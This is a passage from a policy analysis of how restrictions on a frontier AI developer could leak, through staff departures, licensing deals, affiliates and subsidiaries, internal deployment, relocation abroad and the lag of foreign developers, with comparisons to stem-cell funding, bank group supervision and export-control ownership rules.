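But AI chips can change hands without moving. When a regulator restricts one developer, a rival can use the same data center remotely as soon as the contract changes. China's ban covered the machines themselves, which had to leave the country to keep running lawfully. I therefore expect chips to change hands faster after an order against one AI developer than after a national ban on a type of computing.

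### Staff who can leave on short notice

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce almost any non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to join a competitor after they leave. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. The few exceptions are mainly for people who sell their share of a company. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's supreme court refused to add one for clauses that restrict an employee only slightly. Since 2024 the statute has also covered non-compete agreements signed in other states.

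An engineer at a restricted developer can therefore resign and start work at a rival within days. She may not take confidential files or use trade secrets, and her old employer can sue if she does. Alphabet's self-driving car company, Waymo, sued Uber after an engineer downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving, and Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. But she may use her skills and general knowledge, which are often hard to distinguish from trade secrets.

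Competitors could instead promise not to hire from a developer that has paused. This is risky under US antitrust law, because companies that agree not to recruit each other's employees limit competition for workers. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over such agreements, and the companies settled. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to employees who had sued. In 2016 the department warned that it would treat such agreements as crimes when they did not serve a wider legitimate collaboration.

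A safety motive would probably not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members should not bid against each other on price because cheap work would endanger the public. Congress could write an exemption for AI, but without one, a lawyer would have good reason to advise a company against signing a no-hire pledge.

### When OpenAI's staff threatened to join Microsoft

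OpenAI came close to losing nearly its whole staff in November 2023. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. By Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire him and co-founder Greg Brockman to run a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Altman returned to OpenAI within five days of his dismissal, and the mass move never happened.

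Microsoft could make OpenAI's staff a credible offer because it already had most of what they would need. It ran OpenAI's models in its own data centers and had a license to much of the company's technology. A competitor without a license would have had to rebuild much of the technology.

The letter shows how quickly a group of researchers can coordinate, but signing it required little sacrifice. Many employees would probably have found the move less attractive than it looked that weekend. They also had a financial reason to pressure the board, since a planned sale of employee shares valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and depended on the company surviving. By contrast, staff whose developer faces a government order could not get their old jobs back by threatening to quit, and some might agree with the order.

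### Hiring a team and licensing its technology

Large companies have since found a way to get a startup's team and the right to use its technology without buying the startup. The large company hires the founders and the engineers it wants, and pays the startup for a license. Much of that money goes to the startup's investors. The startup usually carries on with its remaining staff, and because it is still a separate company, the large company may avoid a long merger review.

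| Date | Buyer | Startup | Reported value | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft | Inflection AI | About $650 million | Two co-founders and most of the staff |
| August 2024 | Google | Character.AI | About $2.7 billion | Both founders and part of the research team |
| July 2025 | Google | Windsurf | About $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and some of the research staff |
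| December 2025 | Nvidia | Groq | About $20 billion | The founder, the president and other staff |

Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of the Inflection team counted as a merger, although it then cleared the deal. A rival that took over a restricted developer's team could face a similar review, but the team might already be working for the rival when the review began.

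The license removes a major obstacle, because the new employer can use the startup's code and methods openly. If an order forbids training, the developer might also willingly sell a license to recover some of its investment. The order would not affect the buyer unless regulators had written it to cover transferring the technology as well as using it.

Google's deal with Character.AI also shows how staff may follow computing power. The deal brought back Noam Shazeer, a prominent researcher who had left Google to found the startup. Less than two years later, Hindustan Times reports, he told one of his teams that Google had cut its computing allocation in favor of another project, and shortly afterward he left for OpenAI. The newspaper doesn't say that he left because of the cut. Still, researchers whose work needs thousands of chips have an obvious motive to leave a company that is no longer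 allowed to use them for training, and an order against one developer gives many people that motive at once.

### Where stem-cell research went after 2001

Stem-cell research is a better-measured example of how researchers respond to a restriction on their field. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money. The rule applied to federal grants nationwide, so it was much broader than an order against one company, but it too left people free to continue elsewhere.

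Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by counting the papers that cited 16 important early studies in the field. They compared American papers with foreign ones, before and after the policy. To account for other changes in world science, they did the same for RNA interference, a method of switching off genes. Researchers had also pioneered that method in the United States in 1998, but the policy didn't affect it.

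American stem-cell research fell 35–40% below the expected level. The gap was 59% in 2002 and 2003 and averaged 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 it was no longer statistically significant. Researchers at the 25 leading universities recovered almost completely, probably because they could find other money. The shortfall was also smaller for papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues than for those they wrote without them.

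A later study found less damage. In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) counted 1,847 publications in the field through 2010 and found no significant effect on the American total. The US produced 34% of them, compared with 31% of other stem-cell papers and 34% of papers on RNA interference. Both studies found an early dip, which largely disappears in an average over the whole decade. Vakili and colleagues give much of the credit for the recovery to state governments, which were providing $250 million by 2007, but Furman and colleagues note that little state money had arrived when the rebound began.

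The restriction changed where research was done, even if it hardly reduced the total. American research became concentrated in states that paid for it, and California produced 30% of US publications. Almost 30% of American papers had foreign co-authors, who came disproportionately from countries with permissive rules. Officials and scientists in China, India and Brazil told another researcher that American reluctance had given them an opportunity. Furman and colleagues estimated the American shortfall by comparing American research with foreign research, so if foreign laboratories did more because the US was doing less, part of that shortfall is really foreign growth.

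The recovery took years and seems to have been weakest in the work the policy targeted most directly, the creation of new cell lines. Vakili and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Moon and Cho, who found that American scientists did relatively less of this research. This suggests that a restriction on AI could delay the work it names even if the researchers stay productive in related areas.

The comparison with stem-cell research is weaker on how the work moved. A stem-cell scientist could keep her job and publish with a colleague in Israel, but AI companies guard their methods and rarely let staff develop a model jointly with a competitor. An AI researcher who wanted to continue restricted work would therefore usually have to change employers. Private grants helped leading universities continue stem-cell research, whereas AI work would depend on chips, and only a few companies have enough of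 them for frontier training.

### What people remember, what papers disclose and what weights contain

A researcher who changes employers remembers which ideas worked and which failed, and knowing what to avoid can save a rival months of experiments. But she cannot memorize the training code, the cleaned-up data or the records of thousands of earlier runs. Frontier developers also divide work among many people, so someone who spent two years on one part of the training process may know little about the rest.

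Anyone can read a developer's published papers, even if the developer is restricted, but papers vary widely in how much they reveal. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and the amount of computing used. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model described how to train a model to reason through reinforcement learning, and other groups began reproducing the approach within weeks. An order that stopped a developer from publishing would slow the spread of know-how through papers, but it would not affect those already in circulation.

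A rival with a model's weights, or trained parameters, could run the model and train it further without repeating the original training run. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up two terabytes and would fit on a portable drive. The rival would not learn from the weights how the developer chose the data or what it would take to build a better model from scratch. Departing employees have no right to take weights, so a rival can get them only by theft unless the developer licenses or publishes them.

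Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* claims, without giving data, that the expertise individuals remember is "probably insufficient" for a company to compete with American rivals. The history of AI startups supports this only for the first year or two. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and released the first Claude model in March 2023. A year later, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was competitive with the best models available. xAI hired researchers from several leading developers when it started in 2023, and released Grok 3, a model close to the frontier, in early 2025.

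These examples are startups that did well, but others with equally experienced founders have produced much less, or nothing public. The successful ones also raised billions of dollars and had access to large numbers of chips, which suggests that remembered expertise can be enough when combined with money and computing power. They took about two to three years to catch up, which would be a long delay for a restriction meant to buy time.

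Redwood Research's claim is reasonable for the case it describes, a company that flees abroad without its chips, code or bank accounts, but it has little bearing on leakage to an established rival. Someone who joins such a rival has a much easier task, since the rival already has a working training system and needs only the pieces it is missing. One person who knows how a competitor solved a particular problem might be very useful there and of almost no use to a company starting over.

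The value of each piece also depends on how much the rival already knows. If the leading developers are only a few months apart, as Amodei believes, their researchers have probably reached many of the same conclusions independently, so a few departures would bring a rival only small gains. A company further behind has more to learn from a new hire but is less likely to have the chips to use what she knows.

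### Keeping staff in place

A restricted developer can pay departing employees to stay out of the market for a while. In Britain, a contract can require several months' notice, during which the employee is paid but doesn't work, which is called garden leave. Press reports in 2025 said that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, was using non-compete clauses of up to a year for some staff and paying them during that time. Employees' knowledge becomes less valuable with each month they are away from work.

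In California a developer can't rely on this, because an employee can usually quit without notice and a clause that tied her to the company might count as an illegal restraint. The developer can still pay her to stay, for instance with a bonus that she receives only if she is there when the restriction ends. At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million a year per engineer, keeping 500 engineers for six months costs $250 million, about what Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX for two and a half days of computing power. A developer should therefore be able to afford to keep most of its engineers. The most sought-after researchers could cost far more, because rivals have offered some of them packages worth more than $100 million.

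Pay alone may not keep people who want to build the next model. Reassigning them to safety work lets them use the same skills and, if the developer has spare chips, the same equipment. OpenAI used its August pause to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, which is work for people who know how its training systems run. Reassignment is especially suitable when the order requires better safeguards, because the staff can then help end the restriction.

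Moving researchers to safety work is less likely to keep them if their specialty has little to do with safety, or if nobody knows how long the restriction will last. An engineer who expects to resume training models in two months has little reason to leave, and she may hold shares that will recover when the order ends. If the order has no end date, her shares lose value and her knowledge goes out of date while she waits, so a rival's offer becomes more attractive every month.

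## Subsidiaries, affiliates and partners of a restricted developer

Another company in a restricted developer's group may already have chips, engineers and a copy of the model, and it can carry on with the restricted work unless the order also applies to it. A rival can use the developer's chips and engineers only after they leave the developer.

An order normally binds the legal person it names, and a large company consists of many legal persons. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign companies and organizations that exporters may not supply with controlled goods without a license. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), a listing used to apply to a company's branches in the same country, even those with a different name, but not to a subsidiary with its own legal identity.

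Federal injunctions go a little further, binding a company's officers, employees and agents, and anyone else who knows about the injunction and actively helps the company break it. A sister company that sold a forbidden model on the developer's behalf would risk being held in contempt, but it would have a better defense if it sold the model for itself under a license it got years earlier.

### Who may fall outside the order

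Subsidiaries are the easiest to restrict because the developer controls them. The regulator can order the developer to make its subsidiaries comply, and the developer then breaks the order if it lets one of them keep selling the model. But if a carelessly drafted order bars only the developer from selling, a foreign sales subsidiary with its own license might argue that it can continue.

A developer can't make its parent company comply with a restriction. Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models, for example, but Google sells them. If an order named only Google DeepMind, Google could claim that it was free to keep selling the models, so the regulator would have to address an order to Google directly.

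A developer may have too little power over a joint venture to make it comply. OpenAI and the Japanese investment company SoftBank announced an equally owned venture in 2025 to sell AI services to Japanese businesses. An order covering "companies that OpenAI controls" might not apply to it. OpenAI could still cut off the venture's access to its models, unless the venture had its own copy and a lasting right to use it.

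A new company with the same founders is harder to restrict, since the restricted developer owns none of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security worried about a similar tactic, in which listed companies set up new foreign companies to get around their listing, and it had to keep publishing rules that added these companies by name. Thomas's proposal to extend restrictions case by case would have the same drawback, because the regulator would always act after the new company had started work.

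A cloud partner's rights to a model may outlast the developer's permission to sell it. Under an agreement announced in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI and has rights to its models and products through 2032. If an order stopped OpenAI from selling a model, Microsoft could argue it was selling under its own license. This problem did not arise in June 2026, because Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 also cut off customers of the big cloud services.

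A customer can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the customer's own data. If the modified model runs on the developer's servers, it disappears along with the original, but a customer who has downloaded an open-weight model keeps the modified version. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a customer counts as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁵, far more than almost any customer would use. The original developer therefore remains the legal provider of the model, even though it can't change the copies that customers have downloaded.

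### How bank regulators treat a group

Bank regulators learned to supervise whole groups partly because of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which they shut down in July 1991 after discovering enormous frauds. Its holding company and one of its banks were in Luxembourg and another bank was in the Cayman Islands, so no single regulator saw all its accounts. In 1992 the Basel Committee, which sets international bank standards, called for every international bank to have a home regulator that supervises the entire group. The regulator adds up the capital and risks of the parent and its subsidiaries and leaves out what they owe one another.

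American law defines such a group by control. A company controls a bank if it has at least 25% of a class of the bank's voting shares, can choose most of the bank's directors, or, in the Federal Reserve's judgment, has a controlling influence over the bank.

Sections 23A and 23B of the US Federal Reserve Act also limit a bank's dealings with its affiliates. A bank's loans to any one affiliate, together with certain similar dealings, may not exceed 10% of the bank's capital, or 20% for all affiliates combined. Loans need collateral, and their terms must be about as good for the bank as those an unrelated company would offer. A bank with $10 billion in capital can therefore lend a sister company at most $1 billion.

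A cap of this kind could work for a restricted developer's computing power, because an affiliate that gets a tenth of the chips gets roughly a tenth of the benefit. It wouldn't work for model weights, because an affiliate with one copy can run the model on as many chips as it has. A regulator would have to ban the transfer of weights altogether, and even a ban would come too late if the affiliate already had them.

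Before the 2008 crisis, banks got around group-wide rules by moving assets into companies they did not formally own. These companies, called conduits or structured investment vehicles, bought long-term assets such as mortgage securities and paid for them with short-term debt that had to be renewed every few weeks or months. Banks often promised to supply cash if investors stopped buying the debt. A bank needed $8 of capital for $100 of ordinary corporate loans on its own books, but under a 2004 US rule it needed only about 80 cents for a short-term promise of cash to a conduit holding the same loans.

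In August 2007 many investors stopped renewing the debt. Banks still bore the risk, although they had been required to hold little capital against it, and they had to support the vehicles or take back the assets. That December Citigroup took $49 billion onto its own books.

A test based on share ownership would have missed these vehicles, since outsiders usually held the shares. Since 2010, American accounting rules have required a bank to count a vehicle as its own if the bank directs the vehicle's most important activities and could bear significant losses or receive significant gains from it. A restricted developer could similarly set up a formally independent company that runs the developer's model on the developer's chips. A regulator would find such a company by asking who supplies its model and who pays if the business fails.

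### Companies that moved money internally

Restrictions can also leak through a customer's corporate group, even when they cover every regulated supplier. *How CCyBs travel* (Imbierowicz, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) studies a bank rule called the countercyclical capital buffer. When lending in a country grows quickly, its regulator can require banks to hold extra capital against loans to borrowers there. Foreign banks have to apply the same rate, so a German bank lending to a company in Norway uses the Norwegian buffer.

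The study followed German companies with foreign subsidiaries from 2014 to 2019. During that period, ten of the 29 countries in its sample raised their buffers, while Germany kept its own at zero. Because the countries acted at different times, the researchers could compare companies whose subsidiaries were already affected with companies whose subsidiaries were not. They used German records of individual loans and data on how much parents lent to their own subsidiaries.

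These are the effects of raising a host country's buffer by one percentage point, as given in a summary by Imbierowicz and colleagues, *When foreign capital buffers come home*:

| Where the change occurred | Effect |
|---|---|
| Bank lending to the subsidiary | Down about 10.6% |
| Nonbank lending to the subsidiary | No change |
| The parent's lending to the subsidiary | Up about 36% |
| The subsidiary's total debts and other liabilities | No significant change |
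| The parent's borrowing from banks in Germany | Up about 4.1% |
| The parent's borrowing from nonbanks in Germany | Up about 15% |

Parents replaced all the bank credit their subsidiaries lost, so the leakage rate was about 100% if measured by the subsidiaries' funding. The risk moved to Germany, where the parents' probability of default rose by 9 to 10 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), about a quarter of the average. The result held in a comparison of 89 affected parents with similar companies that had no subsidiary in a country with a buffer.

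Imbierowicz and colleagues caution that they observed only lending by German banks and nonbanks, so the groups' worldwide debt may not have risen. Parents may also have borrowed extra as insurance against further tightening. The buffer still partly worked, because banks had to hold more capital against any lending they continued in those countries.

Something similar could happen with AI if a regulator stopped every developer from selling a type of model in one country. A multinational company could have its parent abroad send the requests and pass the answers to its local subsidiary. The local regulator would see usage fall and the foreign regulator would see it rise, but neither would see the connection. Imbierowicz and colleagues describe the same problem among bank supervisors, who see the loans in their own country but not the parent's loan to its subsidiary. They recommend sharing data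 on lending within corporate groups, which would need no new legal instrument.

Resources can also flow to the parent. Biermann and Huber (2023) found in *Tracing the International Transmission of a Crisis Through Multinational Firms* that when a credit shock hit parent companies in Germany, their foreign affiliates lent to them and then grew more slowly. By analogy, a developer under a training ban at home might use chips that its foreign subsidiaries own or rent.

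### How an ownership test works

In September 2025, the Commerce Department replaced its old approach to affiliates with the Affiliates Rule, which automatically applies Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed companies. The rule adds together the stakes of different listed owners. A company that meets the test also counts as a restricted owner when the test is applied to companies it owns stakes in.

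Suppose companies A and B are on the list. The first two rows below follow an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the others extend it.

| Company | Restricted owners and their stakes | Total | A's and B's stakes multiplied down the chain | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A has 35%, B has 15% | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| D | C has 50% | 50% | 25% | Yes |
| E | D has 60% | 60% | 15% | Yes |
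| F | A has 35%, B has 14% | 49% | 49% | No |
| G | None (F owns all of it) | 0% | 49% | No |

The rule restricts E, in which A and B together have an economic interest of only 15%, but not G, in which they have 49%. The test works this way because a majority owner can usually direct a company and then use it to direct the next one. It also leaves an obvious way to avoid the rule, since A and B escape it at F by giving up one percentage point.

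If companies A and B jointly own company C and face different restrictions, C gets the stricter set, even if the owner with the stricter restrictions holds only 15%. Exporters are liable for violations even if they made an honest mistake. If an exporter knows that a listed company has a stake in a customer but doesn't know how large it is, the exporter has to find out, get a license or find an exception that applies.

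According to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*, the rule depends on ownership rather than control, so a company that is 40% owned by a listed company is not automatically restricted, even if the listed company runs it through board seats. The rule also leaves out American companies. It covers companies that a listed company owns, but not its parent or a sister company under the same unlisted parent, unless the government lists them separately. If an order against an AI developer used the same test, it would therefore cover the developer's majority-owned subsidiaries but not a parent like Google, a partner like Microsoft or a new company owned by the founders.

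The rule was in force for only six weeks. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it as part of a trade truce, in which China suspended its new export controls on rare earth minerals. The bureau has since extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, and the rule will return after that date unless the bureau acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the bureau has not yet considered the public comments on the rule or said whether it will change the rule. For now, exporters can again supply an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company if the subsidiary is legally separate and no other restriction applies.

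### Anthropic's ownership rule for customers

Anthropic had introduced its own ownership test a few weeks before the Commerce Department did. It already refused to serve customers in countries such as China, but Chinese companies kept using its models through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organizations whose ownership puts them under the control of such countries, wherever they operate, including any more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

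A joint venture exactly half-owned by a Chinese company would meet the Commerce Department's threshold if that company were on the Entity List, but it would fall just short of Anthropic's. Anthropic could still refuse it under its broader wording about control. Anthropic's test is also based on where the owner has its headquarters, so it can cover the many Chinese technology groups with holding companies in places like the Cayman Islands.

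An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", as reported in TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns*. A lawyer quoted in the same article called the rule the first formal public ban of its kind by a major American AI company. He expected its immediate effect to be modest, partly because many Chinese groups had already chosen local models.

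Some of the companies targeted by Anthropic's restrictions seem to have found ways around them. In July 2026, Chang's *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* relayed reports that Ant Group and ByteDance had accessed Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* also lists Microsoft's Azure cloud, VPNs (which hide a user's location) and account workarounds. Anthropic responded by increasing detection and closing accounts.

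Before September 2025, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore might have used Claude without breaking Anthropic's rules. Under the new terms, the same use counts as evasion. The wider definition gave Anthropic a reason to close the account, but Anthropic still had to find it, and a customer that buys through a cloud service may be harder to identify. The reports don't include the number of companies that stopped using Claude after the change, so it is unclear from them whether the rule mostly worked.

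### Using the model inside the company

A developer barred from releasing a model can still use it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this internal deployment, where a system does useful work only inside the organization that built it. Employees may use versions with fewer safeguards that comply with any request, and a model may be able to change code or start training runs. A release ban alone might therefore delay the next model very little, and could even speed it up if the developer gave its researchers the chips that would have served customers.

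Kwon and Casper compared how four sets of rules, some in force and some only proposed, treated internal use as of January 2026:

- California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define deployment as making a model available to a third party. Large developers also have to assess the risks of internal use and send regulators a confidential summary every quarter. But they need to review those assessments before using a model internally only if they use it "extensively", a term that neither law defines.
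- The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would make developers hand over code and model weights on request. Its main penalty is a ban on deployment, which it defines as release outside the developer's custody, so the ban would have no effect on a system that never leaves.
- The EU's AI Act probably covers most internal use, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use. It exempts those built solely for scientific research. Regulators get the most detailed reports on general-purpose models, however, only when a developer places one on the market.

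Regulators may also know too little to enforce these rules. Customers, journalists and outside researchers notice what a released model does, but nobody outside the company sees an internal one. Under the federal bill, officials could demand documents only from developers they already knew about. New York's law requires large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not the models they run. An internal model can also change every day. If a developer assesses a model in January and adjusts it throughout February, the model may be far more capable by March, even though the developer judged each change too small to report.

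The June 2026 order covered some internal use because it also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, but American staff could still use the models to build the next one.

Kwon and Casper suggest basing the rules on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or lets it use sensitive infrastructure. But regulators would have to trust the developer's description of the system. A limit on the total computing used to run an unassessed model would be easier to verify, but some dangerous systems need little computing and some harmless ones need a lot. A complete ban on internal use would stop the developer from fixing the problem. Anthropic could not have tested its new classifier on Fable 5 if its staff had not been able to run the model.

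Internal use becomes affiliate use when a sister company's employees get access to the model. Whether a sister company counts as a third party under the state laws is debatable, and a developer could reasonably claim that sharing a model within its group is still internal. A group the size of Google's has more employees than most AI developers have business customers.

### How wide to draw the line

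A wider definition closes more of these routes, but it also burdens companies that have nothing to do with the restricted work. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its Entity List change to produce only about 170 more license applications a year, but that figure leaves out the much larger number of ownership checks that exporters would make on customers that turn out to be unaffected. The bureau asked for comments on a lower threshold, which would catch company F in the example but make exporters trace many more minority stakes.

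The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how broad a restriction can be. Hegseth claimed that military contractors could do no business at all with the company, which would have applied even to a contractor that used Claude only for its own payroll. Restricting that use would not have protected any weapons system, but the claim gave contractors a reason to leave Anthropic.

The Commerce Department's rule eases the burden by letting an affiliate apply for an exemption, but the affiliate remains restricted until officials decide. An AI company that sells by the hour could lose more customers during a few weeks of waiting than the restriction was meant to affect.

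An order could instead apply to the model, binding everyone who runs it or holds its weights under an agreement with the developer. This would cover a parent, a joint venture or a cloud partner that had a copy, without restricting the rest of their business. SpaceX develops Grok but also rents chips to Anthropic. If a regulator froze all of SpaceX's AI computing because of a fault in Grok, Anthropic's customers would lose capacity too. An order limited to Grok would not affect that lease, but it would also have to cover models derived from Grok, or SpaceX could retrain it slightly and sell it under another name.

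## Development moving to, or growing in, other countries

People who warn that a restriction will drive AI development abroad can mean that the restricted developer will relocate and take its chips, staff and models with it. They can also mean that it will stay put while foreign developers, which the restriction does not bind, win its customers or catch up with its technology. A government can use its export and financial laws to block a relocation, but it has far less power over a company already operating in Beijing or Paris.

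### Why a US developer would struggle to leave

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that the US government could stop a frontier developer from leaving and probably would. To escape American control, the company would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property. If it moved its headquarters abroad but kept renting from American cloud providers, officials could still enforce a restriction through those providers.

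Advanced AI chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations, which the president can change without Congress. Shipping a developer's own chips abroad counts as an export even without a sale. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, but a frontier developer would need to move millions. At 3,000 chips per shipment, moving one million would take more than 330 shipments, all from data centers that are easy to watch.

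The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest, if there is an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A company could hardly leave the United States without such transactions. If the president blocked them, banks, shipping firms and cloud providers that helped the company would face penalties, and any international bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would have to turn it away. The company also could not easily leave its American chips behind and buy new ones, because the government could threaten chipmakers' access to American equipment and software.

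Redwood Research concludes that developers can't credibly threaten to relocate. It adds that stopping a company from leaving is legally much easier than nationalizing it, because a president can't seize private property without Congress.

The legal case is weaker for model weights, which a company can copy to another country in hours. The Commerce Department created an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models in January 2025, then dropped it in May before companies had to comply. The order against Fable 5 shows that officials can impose a new control quickly. But the emergency powers law exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 federal courts relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. A developer could try the same defense for its weights, though it would still need somewhere to run them.

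### Possible ways around the barriers

A company could rent chips already abroad, for instance in the Gulf or Southeast Asia. But most of those chips are American designs exported under American rules. The November 2026 rules on renting to Chinese companies limited who could use chips already in other countries. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report that data centers in the region then had excess capacity. A relocating developer could find spare chips there, but Washington could extend the rules to that developer.

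A gradual move is more plausible. If a developer doubled its computing power every year and put all the new chips abroad, half its capacity would be outside the United States after one year and three-quarters after two, without moving any existing chips. Redwood Research expects a slow departure to provoke a backlash too, but it notes that the government has withdrawn a Biden-era rule that made companies keep at least half their computing power at home. OpenAI announced a large data center in Abu Dhabi in May 2025 with Washington's support. The new chips would still need export licenses, so a gradual move would weaken American control without ending it.

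Founders and engineers can move abroad with their own money, and Redwood Research concedes that the government probably couldn't prevent this. They would arrive without the chips, code or weights. The French developer Mistral gives some idea of how such a company might do. Three researchers left Google DeepMind and Meta to found it in 2023 in Paris, where they already worked, and it has been able to buy American chips. In May 2025 its Mistral Medium 3 scored about 12 points below OpenAI's o3 on the Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI compiles from many benchmark results. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so Mistral was roughly ten months behind after two years of work. That is a respectable result for a startup, but a company like Mistral would not quickly replace a restricted frontier developer.

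The government might also not want to stop a departure. The Trump administration has been more lenient about chip sales to China, which suggests that commercial interests can outweigh security concerns. Redwood Research replies that chip sales earn money for American companies, while a departing developer would take its profits elsewhere. It expects the government to block moves to allied countries too, since Washington has pressured allies before over chip exports and sanctions on Iran. This reply is fairly convincing if the federal government imposed the restriction, because it would presumably want the restriction to hold, but less so if a state or a previous administration did.

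All these barriers depend on American control of chips, banks and cloud services. Britain or France could not stop a developer in the same way, so developers could more easily avoid their restrictions by moving. Moving is also easier for a company that needs few chips of its own. Manus, a startup founded in China that built AI agents on other companies' models, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025.

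### What followed threats to leave

OpenAI's best-known threat to leave the European Union concerned sales, because the company had no development there to move. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Within days he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI announced a Dublin office that September, and in July 2025 it said it would sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied officials to soften the draft law, so the threat may have been part of a negotiation.

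OpenAI had already blocked ChatGPT in Italy that spring, after the country's data protection authority ordered it at the end of March to stop processing Italians' data. It restored access about four weeks later, once it had made changes. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two business days of the block and then recovered. They also found more use of tools for getting around internet blocks, so some of the recovery probably came from users evading the block. OpenAI's development in California continued as before.

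Other companies have held products back. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who study how companies respond to AI regulation, note that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty, and that Google withdrew from China over censorship. None of the three companies moved its research because of the rules in these cases.

Companies also cite the risk of relocation when asking for things other than lighter regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Anthropic's 2025 warning to the US government that developers "may be forced to relocate overseas" if the country did not provide enough energy. A developer's choice of location depends on power, chips, investors and staff as well as the law. These factors still make the United States hard to leave. Its private AI investment was $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's (2026) summary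 of Stanford University's annual AI Index.

### How far foreign developers trail

If relocation is unlikely, most leakage to other countries would come from developers already there. How much they could gain depends partly on how far behind they are.

Epoch AI measures this lag in time. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model released so far and finds the last date on which the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. For example, China's first model to match GPT-4 arrived in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4. In a later comparison of open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI replaced the one-point margin with a statistical test. Under that test, an open-weight model has caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two comparisons largely cover the same companies.

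Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can break into computers. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares the best open-weight models with earlier closed models that performed about as well. The table also includes the AI Futures Project's estimate and the most recent press estimate.

| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
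|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, general capability | 2023 to about December 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general capability | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 under a stricter test |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | Models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
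| AI Futures Project | Chinese and US developers | August 2026 | 4 to 8 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese and Western models | November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

In all the estimates, the lag is several months, and less than a year on average. The estimates differ as much because of their methods as because of the models.

Small choices in scoring can change the estimated lag between models by months. On April 7, 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.1, which scored 149.94 on the index. GPT-5 had scored 150.00 eight months earlier. If a model must beat an older one outright to count as having caught up, GLM-5.1 was eight months behind. If a one-point difference counts as a tie, GLM-5.1 matched GPT-5 and was less than five months behind, because the first model it trailed was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, with a score of 153.45. Another method converts the gap in points into time.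 Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points in early 2026, which is about seven months of progress if the frontier rises 14 points a year.

The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it shrinks whenever a follower releases a model and grows until the follower's next release. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index after its release in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). An observer in July would have thought China had nearly caught up, though Kimi K3 had not changed by September.

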